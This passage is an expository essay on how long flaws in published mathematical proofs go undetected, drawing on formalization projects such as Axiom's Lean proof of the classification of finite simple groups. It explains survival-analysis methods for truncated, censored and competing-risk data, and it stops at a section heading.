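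The most recent physics case is a theorem in a 2006 paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, an extension of the standard model of particle physics. The theorem stated that a certain condition was enough to make the model's potential stable, meaning that the energy cannot fall without limit. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* reports that Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath found the error by accident while trying to formalize the paper in Lean. He found a case that met the condition but was not stable. He thinks the error matters a great deal for the paper but probably not for the later work that cites it.

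The table also includes the flaw that Axiom found in 2026 in a proof by John Walter, and five flaws from Bernstein's list that were found in other ways. Each lag is the year the flaw was found minus the year the proof was published.

| Paper | Published | Exposed | Lag | Found by | Grade | What became of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roby, divided powers | 1965 | 2024 | 59 | Formalization | False lemma (probably) | True, by another proof |
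| Walter, Unbalanced Group Theorem | 1986 | 2026 | 40 | Formalization | False lemma | True, by a new proof |
| Eisert and colleagues, quantum games | 1999 | 2019 | 20 | Formalization | False theorem | "Miracle move" claim false |
| Two-Higgs-doublet stability | 2006 | 2026 | 20 | Formalization | False theorem | False as stated |
| Shchur, Morse lemma | 2013 | 2018 | 5 | Formalization | Repairable slip | True, by a new proof |
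| Aumann, agreement theorem | 1976 | 2026 | 50 | Formalization | Undecided | Possibly no flaw |
| Roos, inverse limits | 1961 | 2002 | 41 | Other means | False theorem | Counterexample |
| Baker, entire functions | 1970 | 2018 | 48 | Other means | False lemma | Flaw beyond repair |
| Alesker, Theorem A | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | Other means | Undecided | Open when retracted |
| Rogaway, OCB2 encryption | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Other means | False theorem | Practical attacks |
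| Hofheinz and colleagues, encryption | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | Other means | False theorem (under a plausible assumption) | Erratum in 2021 |

Shchur's paper has the mildest grade because the theorem is true and the error was in a step of the proof, but "slip" understates the trouble the error caused. The grades measure how much of a paper was false, and the effort needed to repair it would have to go in a separate column.

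Excluding Aumann's paper, whose status is undecided, the five formalization lags have a median of 20 years and a mean of 28.8. All five exposures happened between 2018 and 2026, so the older papers were bound to have longer lags. A straight line fitted to the lags falls by about 1.1 years for each later year of publication, but this doesn't show that flaws are being exposed faster.

The difference between the median of 20 years and the 10.5 years for Bernstein's fourteen entries could just as well come from the choice of papers as from formalization finding flaws that are harder to see. Roby's and Walter's papers were old when anyone formalized them, and formalizers wanted them because later mathematics depends on them. Readers had also already had decades to find the easier flaws.

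The theorem survived in the three mathematics papers, but the claim was false in the two physics papers. Tooby-Smith's explanation is that physicists tend to give fewer explicit details in their theorems and sometimes miss something as a result. That may be right, but five papers are too few to confirm it.

Several other cases lack information the table needs. The gap that the *LeanMarathon* agents found in an Erdős–Graham proof became public in 2026, but a coder would have to add the date when a journal accepted the proof and decide whether the gap is a flaw or just an omitted detail. Eberl mentions a proof in an economics journal that nobody could easily repair. Somebody eventually proved a stronger statement with a much more complicated argument. This case lacks the dates when the flawed version gained acceptance and when the flaw became public.

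AI-written proofs provide no data on this lag yet. Xena reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's 722 papers within weeks of their release. None of the three came with Lean code, so formalization played no part in catching the error. There is also no journal acceptance date from which to measure a lag.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that lists the pieces from which all finite groups are built. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the theorem's original proof as roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

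Axiom announced on October 26, 2026 that it had formalized the whole proof in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, and that AI agents worked on many of them at once. An agent that needed a result nobody had yet formalized handed that job to another agent.

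The classification of finite simple groups as a whole has no usable acceptance date. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one large case was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied a 1,221-page proof in 2004. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired another omitted case. A study of lags therefore has to treat each paper separately.

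The most serious problem that Axiom found was in a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is one of the steps in showing that the list of simple groups is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definitions. For a finite group G, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is normal if it stays the same when every element x in it is replaced by gxg⁻¹, for any g in G.) An involution is an element t, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice. Its centralizer C(t) consists of the elements that commute with t. The group G is unbalanced if, for some involution t,

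O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

An example is A₇, the group of even permutations of seven objects. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The permutations that rotate 5, 6 and 7 commute with t, and together with the identity they form a normal subgroup of C(t) with three elements, so O(C(t)) has at least three elements. But A₇ is simple, which means that its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity. Since A₇ has an even number of elements, O(A₇) contains only the identity. A₇ is therefore unbalanced, and the theorem classifies the unbalanced groups.

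Axiom began with Walter's 1986 proof. According to Huxiu, the proof relied on a closure assertion, which claims that a certain operation on the groups in a family always produces another group in that family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group built from 2 × 2 matrices over a field with 49 elements. There the operation produces a group that Walter's definition explicitly excludes. This happens because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of two. A referee could easily miss an exception that depends on one arithmetical coincidence, since the assertion holds for the examples most people would try.

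Axiom then consulted Richard Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. The mathematicians planned a new route based on a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976, and Axiom's system proved the missing result, called "preservation of simple tops". The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true.

The flaw in Walter's paper has a lag of 40 years, but this does not mean that the classification had no valid proof during that time. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, mention only an issue in "a published argument" for the theorem. Huxiu adds that Axiom considered taking the argument from the second-generation proof, a later reorganization of the classification, but decided against it because it would have added too many dependencies.

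### How many of the sources were flawed

Published accounts of the project give very different numbers of errors because they count different things. Huxiu mentions hundreds of anomalies, including misprints. Axiom says that most of the problems were minor, such as misprints, table errors and dropped hypotheses, but that 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record needed to be resolved. Bernstein, citing Axiom's paper, counts counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. If his cases are mostly the same as Axiom's 34, most of the 34 are false statements rather than gaps. Still, a deviation isn't necessarily a flaw, since a formalizer can depart from a correct argument for convenience.

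The 34 could also be too low. A dropped hypothesis is minor if the author stated it at the start of the chapter and forgot to repeat it. If the hypothesis appears nowhere, the printed theorem may be false, and the omission would count as a flaw under the coding rule, however easy the hypothesis is to add. Misprints, though, should stay out of the count. The first entry in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, which Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues keep for the second-generation proof, is a wrong reference to a textbook. Counting every line of such a list would measure the readers' diligence more than the quality of the proofs.

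The share of flawed works depends on which works are counted in the denominator, even if the numerator is fixed at 34. The project's website gives a total of 715 papers and books, but shows 139 source works next to the initial plan that Axiom gave its agents. The original proof has more than 500 articles. The share also depends on how the deviations are spread. At most 34 works are affected, if each deviation is in a different work, and 17 are affected if each has two.

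| Denominator | Number of works | Share if 34 are flawed | Share if 17 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source works in the agents' initial plan | 139 | 24.5% | 12.2% |
| Articles in the original proof | More than 500 | Under 6.8% | Under 3.4% |
| Papers and books on the project's website | 715 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The right denominator is the number of works whose proofs the agents translated. If the agents kept to their plan, 139 is probably closer to that number, but some of the 34 deviations could be in works outside those 139, in which case dividing one by the other would not give a valid rate. The larger figure, 715, is too high if it includes works that supplied only definitions or background. It is also too high if the agents often proved results their own way, because the coding rule doesn't count a paper as checked when only its theorem has been verified. The published totals therefore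 support little more than a range of 2.4% to 24.5%, and even the upper end is right only if no dropped hypothesis was serious.

Axiom checked all of the classification literature, so these percentages need no confidence interval as a description of it. But they can't be generalized to other literature, because these papers are unusually long and technical, and most appeared before anyone expected a computer to check them. Axiom is also a company that benefits when its software finds errors. Anyone can check a counterexample, but deciding which of the other problems are noteworthy takes judgement. Axiom says it will release its long errata list in consultation with expert group theorists.

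To be useful here, such a list should name the paper behind each deviation, with its year and a grade. It would then give the flawed share for each cohort, which is more informative than the lags because all the exposures date from October 2026, so a paper's lag is just its age. If 10 of 50 papers from 1966 and 10 of 50 from 1986 turn out to be flawed, the flawed share is 20% in both cohorts, but the lags are 60 and 40 years.

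Nie and colleagues provide a possible check on Axiom's count. Two months earlier, in August 2026, their group had released its own formalization of parts of the classification. It includes the theorem of Walter Feit and John Thompson that every group with an odd number of elements can be built up from commutative pieces. The project took about seven months and produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean. Nie and colleagues warn that sources can have defects such as missing conditions, incomplete arguments and incorrect statements, which are initially hard to tell from the formalizer's own mistakes. In a pilot test on ten source items, only six translations were correct before review.

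When two teams check the same papers, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the shared sources, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team caught 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all flaws, the total is 15/0.6 = 25. The two lists together contain 23 different flaws, so about two remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in this way. The method assumes that the teams' finds are independent, which is doubtful because both will tend to catch the obvious flaws. The true total would then be higher than 25. Comparing the lists would also correct some dates, since any flaw that Nie and colleagues had already published in August was exposed then, not when Axiom announced it.

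### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project

Anthropic's August 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is on a similar scale. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal model produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Its agents proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. The article mentions no errors in the published literature.

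In the day-by-day record that Anthropic released, the model tests intermediate statements before relying on them. In one passage it expands both sides of an equation for an elliptic curve, confirms that they agree, and then checks whether a list of the curve's rational points is complete. These tests check the project's own plan, not the published papers.

The lack of reported errors could mean that the literature behind Fermat's Last Theorem is sound, that the model repaired false steps without reporting them, or that nobody compiled a list. The human-led project to formalize the same theorem found Roby's mistake, but the model could have worked around it or never needed divided powers. Until someone compares the formal arguments with the published ones, the papers behind the 13 million lines should be classed as unchecked, even though the theorem itself has been checked.

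Axiom's next large project was the Stacks Project, an open-source reference work on algebra and geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents translated its roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Calculating the flawed share would also require a count of errors. The classification had 34 noteworthy deviations in about 15,000 pages, or one every 441 pages. At that rate, the Stacks Project would have about 17. It probably has fewer, because its maintainers have been correcting it for two decades, whereas journal articles normally stay unchanged.

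The Stacks Project could still be a better source of lags than the classification. Each result has a permanent label and a web page where readers can leave dated comments, and the maintainers keep the text in a public version history. Few journals offer anything comparable. A researcher could find the dates when a proof entered the text, when a reader pointed out a mistake, and when it was corrected.

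The Stacks Project isn't a journal, so its proofs have no acceptance date. A study would have to state that it counts the maintainers' decision to include a proof as acceptance. The comments also come from human readers, so on their own they can't show how long it takes formalization to expose a flaw.

To measure that lag, one would match each error found in Axiom's formalization to the version history. If a proof entered the text in March 2009 and the formalization exposed a flaw in November 2026, the lag would be 17 years and 8 months. If a reader had reported the flaw in 2014, the proof would be recorded as exposed by a reader after about five years, and the formalizers would have seen only the corrected version. Without the comments, a repaired proof could be mistaken for one that was right from the start. Many comments are about misprints, so they would have to go through the same coding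 rule as everything else. No lag could be longer than 21 years, since the project began in 2005.

### Bergman's reviews

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who has long argued for more rigorous proofs, reported a much higher error rate. The algebraist George Bergman showed him the 51 reviews he had written for *Math Reviews*, which publishes short assessments of published mathematical papers. As Bernstein quotes him, Lamport judged from the reviews that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers, or 17. Lamport defined an error as an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author had believed to be correct.

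A rough 95% interval would run from 20% to 46% if the 51 papers were a random sample, but they are the papers that one algebraist, Bergman, reviewed, and they may differ from the rest of mathematics in subject and difficulty. A less careful reviewer would have found fewer errors in the same papers, and Bergman himself presumably missed some. Lamport's definition is also broad, since it includes a false remark in the middle of a proof that any reader could correct. The figure shows that one careful reader can find errors in a large share of the published papers he reviews, but it can't be extended to all of mathematics.

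It also can't be compared directly with the 24.5% for the classification. Lamport would have counted many of the dropped hypotheses that Axiom calls minor, so Axiom's share would be higher by his definition. A fair comparison would require grading Bergman's 17 errors and Axiom's problems by the same rule.

Bergman's reviews have one advantage over the lists of famous mistakes because they include the papers in which he found no errors. Each paper and each review is dated, so one could estimate how long errors last before a careful reader reports them, with the other 34 papers treated as right-censored at the time of review.

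## Estimating the lag from incomplete records

Unlike Bergman's reviews, most records of flawed proofs are incomplete, and the right method depends on what is missing. A list of known errors leaves out every unexposed flaw. A study that follows a cohort of proofs from acceptance includes those with unexposed flaws, but it has to end before all the flaws are exposed. A mass formalization can find most of the flaws in the literature it covers, but it finds them all at about the same time.

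### Why recent flaws seem to come out quickly

A list of known errors is right-truncated because it includes only flaws exposed before it closes. A proof's truncation time runs from its acceptance to the closing date, and its recorded lag cannot be longer. The same limit applies to flaws that readers find. Bernstein's list, whose latest entry dates from October 2026, includes a 2023 paper in which Castillo-Ramirez found a mistake. The delay for that paper could not have exceeded about three years, while the delay for Roos's 1961 paper could have been up to 65 years.

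Suppose lags are exponential with mean m, and c is the truncation time. The mean lag among the flaws on the list is then

E(T | T ≤ c) = m − c / (exp(c/m) − 1)

With a true mean of 20 years in every cohort, a list that closes in 2026 gives these results:

| Year of acceptance | Longest possible lag (years) | Share of flaws on the list | Mean lag on the list (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 50 | 92% | 15.5 |
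| 1986 | 40 | 86% | 13.7 |
| 1996 | 30 | 78% | 11.4 |
| 2006 | 20 | 63% | 8.4 |
| 2016 | 10 | 39% | 4.6 |

Anyone who plotted the last column would conclude that flaws are coming to light much faster than they used to, although nothing has changed.

Under the proposal being tested, a growing lag is a warning, but truncation can hide that growth. If the true mean lag for the 2016 cohort were 40 years instead of 20, its mean on the list would be 4.8 years instead of 4.6, a difference of about eleven weeks. With a constant hazard, the recorded mean for that cohort stays below five years, however long the flaws last.

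The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for right-truncated data, shows the same effect in a simulation of two groups whose hazards differ by a factor of about 7.4. The groups' recorded times are clearly different when the follow-up is long enough to record every event, but almost identical when it is very short.

The bias can be large in real data too. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, analysed 304 people in the UK who had died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. These people died an average of 7.1 days after their first symptoms. When the analysis allowed for people who had fallen ill but not yet died, estimates of the true average ranged from 19 to 36 days, assuming that the times followed a gamma distribution (a generalization of the exponential).

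The correction compares each lag only with the lags that its proof could have shown. Let f be the probability density of the lag, F(t) the probability that a lag is at most t, and cᵢ the truncation time of proof i. An analyst who ignores truncation chooses the distribution that maximizes the product of the f(tᵢ). The corrected version maximizes

L = product, over all recorded flaws, of f(tᵢ) / F(cᵢ)

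Dividing by F(cᵢ) accounts for the small chance that a recent proof had of getting onto the list. Drug safety researchers have the same problem with databases that contain only patients who have already had a side effect. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* compares the naive and corrected estimates for these databases.

The correction works well for old cohorts, but for recent ones it is extremely sensitive to small errors in the recorded mean. In the example, a recorded mean of 4.6 years for the 2016 cohort implies a true mean of 20 years, and 4.8 implies 40, so a few wrong dates could double the estimate.

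### The reverse-time hazard

During the AIDS epidemic, statisticians developed a method that doesn't assume lags follow an exponential or any other particular distribution. Some people had caught HIV from blood transfusions, and researchers wanted to know how long the virus took to cause AIDS. *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola, 1988) explains that nobody knew how many people the transfusions had infected. The data covered only those who had already developed the disease. One version of the data, reused in *Semiparametric tail-index estimation for randomly right-truncated heavy-tailed data* (2021), contains 258 adults who had AIDS by June 30, 1986. The infections date from April 1978 onward, so no incubation period in it can be longer than about eight years.

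Lagakos and colleagues solved the problem by reversing time. Let τ be the longest truncation time on the list, and replace each lag T by τ − T. The condition T ≤ c then becomes τ − T ≥ τ − c, so in reversed time each case enters the study late, at τ − c. A Kaplan–Meier calculation handles late entry easily by leaving each case out of the risk set until it enters.

The ordinary hazard concerns proofs that have gone at least j years without exposure. The reverse-time hazard instead gives the probability that a lag is exactly j, given that it is no longer than j:

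g(j) = P(T = j | T ≤ j)

To estimate it, let Dⱼ be the number of recorded lags equal to j. Let Mⱼ be the number of recorded lags of at most j, counting only proofs accepted early enough to show a lag of j. The estimate of g(j) is Dⱼ/Mⱼ. Multiplying the complements gives the distribution:

F̂(t) = product, over all j from t + 1 to τ, of (1 − Dⱼ/Mⱼ)

Suppose a list closes at the start of 2026 and contains 23 flaws, in proofs accepted at the start of 1996, 2006 and 2016. The lags are grouped by decade:

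| Year of acceptance | Under 10 years | 10 to 20 years | 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2006 | 5 | 3 | Not yet possible |
| 2016 | 5 | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

Adding up the columns puts 15 of the 23 lags, or 65%, under ten years. The reverse-time calculation starts with the longest lags. Only the 1996 cohort can include lags of 20 to 30 years, and 2 of its 10 lags are that long, so the estimated share under 20 years is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Two cohorts can include lags of 10 to 20 years. Together they have 16 lags under 20 years, of which 6 are over ten, so the estimated share of these that are under ten is 1 − 6/16 = 0.625. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimated 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% of all lags under ten years, which matches the complete record of the 1996 cohort.

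But this 50% counts only the flaws exposed within 30 years. Suppose the 1996 cohort contains another 40 flaws that will take longer than 30 years to expose. Then only 5 of its 50 flaws, or 10%, have lags under ten years, yet the list is the same. Seaman and colleagues show that, in general, if some lags are longer than τ, multiplying the distribution up to τ by a constant changes nothing in the data, because the constant cancels out. Lagakos and colleagues therefore claim to estimate only the "identifiable aspects" of the distribution.

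Assuming a particular shape for the distribution allows an estimate despite this, but only by extrapolating. In the COVID-19 example, the estimated proportion of eventual deaths that came more than 30 days after the first symptoms ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the model and how it was fitted. The gamma and log-normal models differed much less over the range the data covered. A good fit to the recorded lags is therefore no evidence about the missing ones.

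The oldest cohort also has a disproportionate influence on the estimate. In the example, the factor of 0.8 is based on just ten flaws, and it is used in the estimate for every shorter lag. A version of Greenwood's formula gives the 50% estimate a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 26% to 74%. When few proofs have long truncation times, Seaman and colleagues advise choosing a shorter horizon. Here, an analyst could instead estimate the share of lags under 20 years that are also under ten. That estimate is 62.5% and uses data from two cohorts.

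Pooling the cohorts assumes that they all have the same distribution of lags, but the proposal depends on whether the lag is changing. Regression methods can relax this assumption and compare cohorts, but only over lags short enough to have been observed in both. With a list from 2026, the 1996 and 2016 cohorts can be compared only on flaws exposed within ten years. We can't tell from that list whether newer proofs have more flaws that take 30 years to expose.

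The AIDS data also show how the unknown part of the distribution affects comparisons. For people infected from 1983 onwards, the *coxrt vignette* estimates that those aged 59 or under had 3.2 times the hazard of older people, assuming no incubation period exceeded the longest follow-up of 3.5 years. The estimate rises to 7.7 if 55% of the older group had longer incubation periods. The data can't show which assumption is right, so the vignette recommends trying a range of values for this percentage.

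Lists of flaws found by formalization have gaps at the early end as well as the late end. *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021) points out that doctors could not properly classify transfusion-related AIDS before 1982, so the records also lack the earliest cases. Ignoring both gaps made the estimated hazard too high. Similarly, the five formalization lags in the earlier table all ended between 2018 and 2026. If hardly anyone was finding flaws this way before 2018, Roby's 1965 paper could only have shown a lag of 53 to 61 years, and Walter's 1986 paper one of 32 to 40. These ranges don't overlap, so the two papers can't show which range is more common, even with a statistical correction.

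### Following a cohort forward

A researcher can avoid truncation by tracking every proof that certain journals accepted in a given year, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. Proofs with no exposed flaw when tracking ends are right-censored. The researcher must keep them in the analysis because, as *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) points out, dropping right-censored cases amounts to right-truncating the data.

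The Kaplan–Meier estimate works here, and so does the Nelson–Aalen estimate, which adds up the shares exposed instead of multiplying the shares that remain:

Ĥ(t) = sum, over all tᵢ ≤ t, of dᵢ/nᵢ

The symbols dᵢ and nᵢ mean the same as in the Kaplan–Meier formula. Ĥ(t) estimates the cumulative hazard, the total hazard a proof has faced since acceptance. In the five-proof example from the first section, Ĥ is 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.58 after ten years. This gives a survival estimate of exp(−0.58) = 0.56, compared with 0.5 from Kaplan–Meier. The two estimates agree closely when the risk set is large.

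The Nelson–Aalen curve is useful because its slope is the hazard. A straight line means a constant hazard, and a bend means that exposures have sped up or slowed down. The estimator assumes no particular shape for the hazard but, like Kaplan–Meier, needs uninformative censoring.

A study that starts late can still use old proofs. If observation begins in 2018, a proof accepted in 1990 enters the risk set at 28 years, provided nobody had exposed a flaw in it by then. It contributes only to estimates for lags of 28 years or more. *Targeted learning of heterogeneous treatment effect curves* (2026) uses the same idea for medical data, dividing the number of events by the number of people who have already entered the study and remain at risk.

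The piecewise-constant model divides time into intervals and assumes that the hazard is constant within each. Its estimate for an interval is the number of exposures divided by the proof-years at risk, where one proof followed for one year contributes one proof-year. Suppose a researcher follows 1,000 proofs accepted at the start of 2010:

| Period | Proof-years (about) | Exposures by formalization | Hazard per year |
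|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2019 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 2020–2024 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2025–2026 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |

The estimated hazard is 25 times higher in the last period than in the first. The more likely explanation is that AI made formalization easier in 2025, but flaws could also become easier to see when a proof is about 15 years old. We can't distinguish these explanations with one cohort, because every proof in it turned 15 in the same year. If the hazard for a cohort from 2000 also jumps in 2025, when its proofs were 25 years old, the calendar year explains the increase better than the proofs' age.

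Long intervals can hide a sudden change, but short ones contain too few exposures for a precise estimate. The two exposures in 2010–2019 are compatible with an expected number from about 0.2 to 7, so even the 25-fold rise is very uncertain.

In the Cox model, which Raff used for machine learning papers, a proof with feature x, such as its length or field, has the hazard

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)

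The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. To estimate β, the method calculates, for each exposure, the probability that this proof would be the next one exposed out of all those in the risk set. Suppose the risk set contains three long proofs and seven short ones. If long proofs have twice the hazard of short ones, the next exposure will be in a long proof with probability 6/13, or 46%. If length makes no difference, the probability is 30%. The estimate of β is the value that best fits the whole sequence of exposures.

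The model assumes that exp(β) is the same at every lag, which could easily be false for formalization. People working by hand may prefer short proofs, while AI agents may later work through the long ones, so length would first lower the hazard and then raise it. Averaging over both periods could make length appear to have no effect.

If a Cox model comparing cohorts starts the clock at acceptance, it compares a 2016 proof in 2026 with a 1996 proof in 2006, since both are ten years old. Few people were formalizing research papers in 2006, so the newer cohort will seem to have a far higher hazard even if its flaws are no easier to find. If the clock runs on calendar time instead, with each proof entering at acceptance, the model compares the two cohorts on the same date. It must then include a proof's age as a separate covariate.

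A forward study cannot estimate lags longer than its follow-up without extrapolating, a limit that *Proximal Survival Analysis for Dependent Left Truncation* (2025) states for right-censored data in general. A forward cohort with 30 years of follow-up still gives more information than a truncated list. It can show what share of accepted proofs had a flaw exposed within ten years, but the list can show only what share of the flaws exposed within 30 years were exposed within the first ten.

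### Checking everything at once

Statisticians have a model for current-status data, which come from studies that examine each subject only once. In a survey that asks children whether they have lost their first baby tooth, the researcher learns each child's age and a yes or no, but not when the tooth fell out. If C is the age at examination and T the age at the event, the researcher sees only C and whether T ≤ C.

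The share of children of each age who say yes estimates F at that age. That share should never fall with age, so the usual method averages neighbouring age groups when the older group has the lower share. If 50% of one group say yes but only 45% of an older group of the same size do, both get 47.5%. With enough ages, the results estimate the whole distribution without any recorded dates.

A dental survey examines each person once and records teeth that have already fallen out. A mass formalization also examines each proof once, but it causes the event being measured, the exposure of a flaw. Each lag therefore equals the proof's age at the date of the project, counted from acceptance.

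If Axiom had run its project in 2036, the lag for Walter's proof would have been 50 years instead of 40, even though the proof, the flaw and the referees' care would have been the same. In any such project, a plot of lag against year of acceptance has a slope of exactly −1. The average lag is the average age of the flawed papers, so it does not measure how long a flaw typically takes to be exposed.

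Treating the findings as current-status data is a related mistake. Suppose a project finds flaws in 10% of proofs from 1976 and 4% of those from 2006. These percentages estimate the share of proofs in each cohort that still had a flaw for the project to find. They do not mean that 10% of proofs are exposed within 50 years and 4% within 20.

The one delay that current-status methods could estimate from a mass formalization is how long readers take to notice flaws. For every flaw the project finds, someone can ask experts whether they already knew about it. The experts can often say only yes or no, because many corrections survive as folklore and nobody remembers when they were first made.

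Suppose a project finds 100 flaws in papers from 1976, of which experts already knew about 78, and 100 in papers from 2006, of which they knew about 45. Readers have then noticed an estimated 78% of flaws within 50 years and 45% within 20. Both figures fit a constant reader hazard of 0.03 a year, since 1 − exp(−0.03 × 50) = 0.78 and 1 − exp(−0.03 × 20) = 0.45. This works only if the project formalizes the papers as originally published, because corrected versions would hide many of the flaws that readers had found. It also assumes that readers noticed flaws equally quickly in both cohorts, because the project observes each cohort at only one age.

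Even with steady formalization, an analyst can misestimate the lag by grouping flaws by the year of exposure instead of the year of acceptance. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* calls this the backward approach. It avoids right truncation, but the estimated delays can be too short or too long, depending on whether cases are increasing or decreasing.

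For example, suppose lags are exponential with a mean of 20 years, and the number of flawed proofs accepted has long grown at a continuous rate of 3% a year. Most of the flaws that could be exposed in 2026 are then in fairly recent proofs, so the average lag among those exposed that year is 1/(0.05 + 0.03) = 12.5 years. If the number had been shrinking by 2% a year, the average would be 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33 years. A change in how fast mathematicians publish can therefore change this average even if the mean lag stays at 20 years.

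### When readers find the flaw first

Once a reader reports a flaw, formalization can no longer be the first to expose it. Discovery by a reader is therefore a competing event, meaning one that prevents the event under study from happening. Such discoveries are too common to ignore, since human readers found most of the flaws on Bernstein's list.

Let U be the time from acceptance to the first exposure by either route. The cause-specific hazard of formalization is the rate at which formalization exposes flaws that nobody has exposed so far:

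h_f(t) = limit, as Δ shrinks to 0, of P(t ≤ U < t + Δ and formalization is first, given U ≥ t) / Δ

The reader hazard h_r(t) has the same form. The cumulative incidence of formalization is the probability that it exposes a flaw by time t, before any reader does:

I_f(t) = integral from 0 to t of S(u) · h_f(u) du

Here S(u) is the probability that neither route has exposed the flaw by time u, so it depends on both hazards.

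Consider only flawed proofs, since a correct one can never have either event. If readers have a constant hazard of 0.03 a year and formalization one of 0.01, the total hazard is 0.04 and S(u) = exp(−0.04u). Formalization exposes flaws at the rate 0.01 · exp(−0.04u). In the end it exposes 0.01/0.04 = 25% of them, with an average lag of 1/0.04 = 25 years. Changing the hazards gives:

| Reader hazard | Formalization hazard | Share exposed by formalization | Mean lag (years) |
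|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 25% | 25 |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 14.3% | 14.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 40% | 20 |

When the reader hazard doubles, the mean lag falls from 25 years to 14.3, even though formalizers work at the same pace as before. Readers find more of the flaws that would have lasted a long time, so the flaws that formalization exposes are mostly those it reaches early.

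We can't tell from the mean lag alone which hazard has changed. The mean rises from 25 years to 28.6 if either the reader hazard drops from 0.03 to 0.025 or the formalization hazard halves to 0.005. Formalization exposes 28.6% of the flaws in the first case and 14.3% in the second. With constant hazards and complete follow-up, dividing formalization's share by the mean lag gives its hazard, which is 0.25/25 = 0.01 before either change. A study that also records discoveries by readers, as the coding rule requires, can therefore estimate both hazards.

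AI makes such records harder to keep. The mistakes that Castillo-Ramirez found with AI count as discoveries by a reader. If AI-assisted checks become common, they will raise the reader hazard and shorten the lag to exposure by formalization. A study could treat AI-assisted reading as a third route to exposure, since it may spread much faster than ordinary reading.

Assuming a constant hazard for readers is also a simplification. Bernstein lists an error in a 2007 cryptography proof by David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer that two teams reported independently, on September 29 and October 3, 2024. Two reports four days apart, after 17 years, suggest that something had drawn attention to the scheme. A piecewise-constant hazard could allow for such bursts.

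Treating discoveries by readers as ordinary censoring, a common mistake, makes one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve overstate the share of flaws that formalization exposes. In the example with hazards of 0.03 for readers and 0.01 for formalization, this gives 1 − exp(−0.01 × 50) = 39% after 50 years, while the true cumulative incidence is 0.25 × (1 − exp(−0.04 × 50)) = 22%. The 39% would be correct if readers found no flaws and formalizers still found them at the same rate. In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis showed that data of this kind can't be used to test whether the two causes of discovery are independent. They may well be dependent, because a flaw that is easy for a reader to see may also come up early in a formalization.

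The cause-specific hazard is easier to estimate. The analyst removes a flaw from the risk set when a reader exposes it, and can then use the Nelson–Aalen, piecewise and Cox methods as before. The resulting hazard is the rate at which formalization exposes flaws that are still hidden.

The Fine–Gray model, which Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999, answers a different question. It keeps flaws that readers have already exposed in the risk set, even though formalization can no longer expose them first. The resulting subdistribution hazard is

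h*(t) = I_f′(t) / (1 − I_f(t))

where I_f′(t) is the rate at which the cumulative incidence is rising. The model assumes that each feature of a proof multiplies h*(t) by the same factor at every lag. This makes it useful for predicting how many flaws of a given kind formalization will be the first to expose.

It is much less useful for explaining why that number changed. In the example, h*(t) falls from 0.01 to 0.0044 after 25 years, although formalization has not slowed down. In the second group, where the reader hazard is 0.06, it falls to 0.0020. An analyst could easily conclude that formalizers were neglecting the second group of proofs, when the only difference is that readers were finding more of its flaws. The ratio between the groups also falls from 1 to 0.45 over the 25 years, which violates the model's assumption that it is constant. Comparing the cause-specific hazards shows whether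 formalization or reading has changed.

### The same problem with retractions

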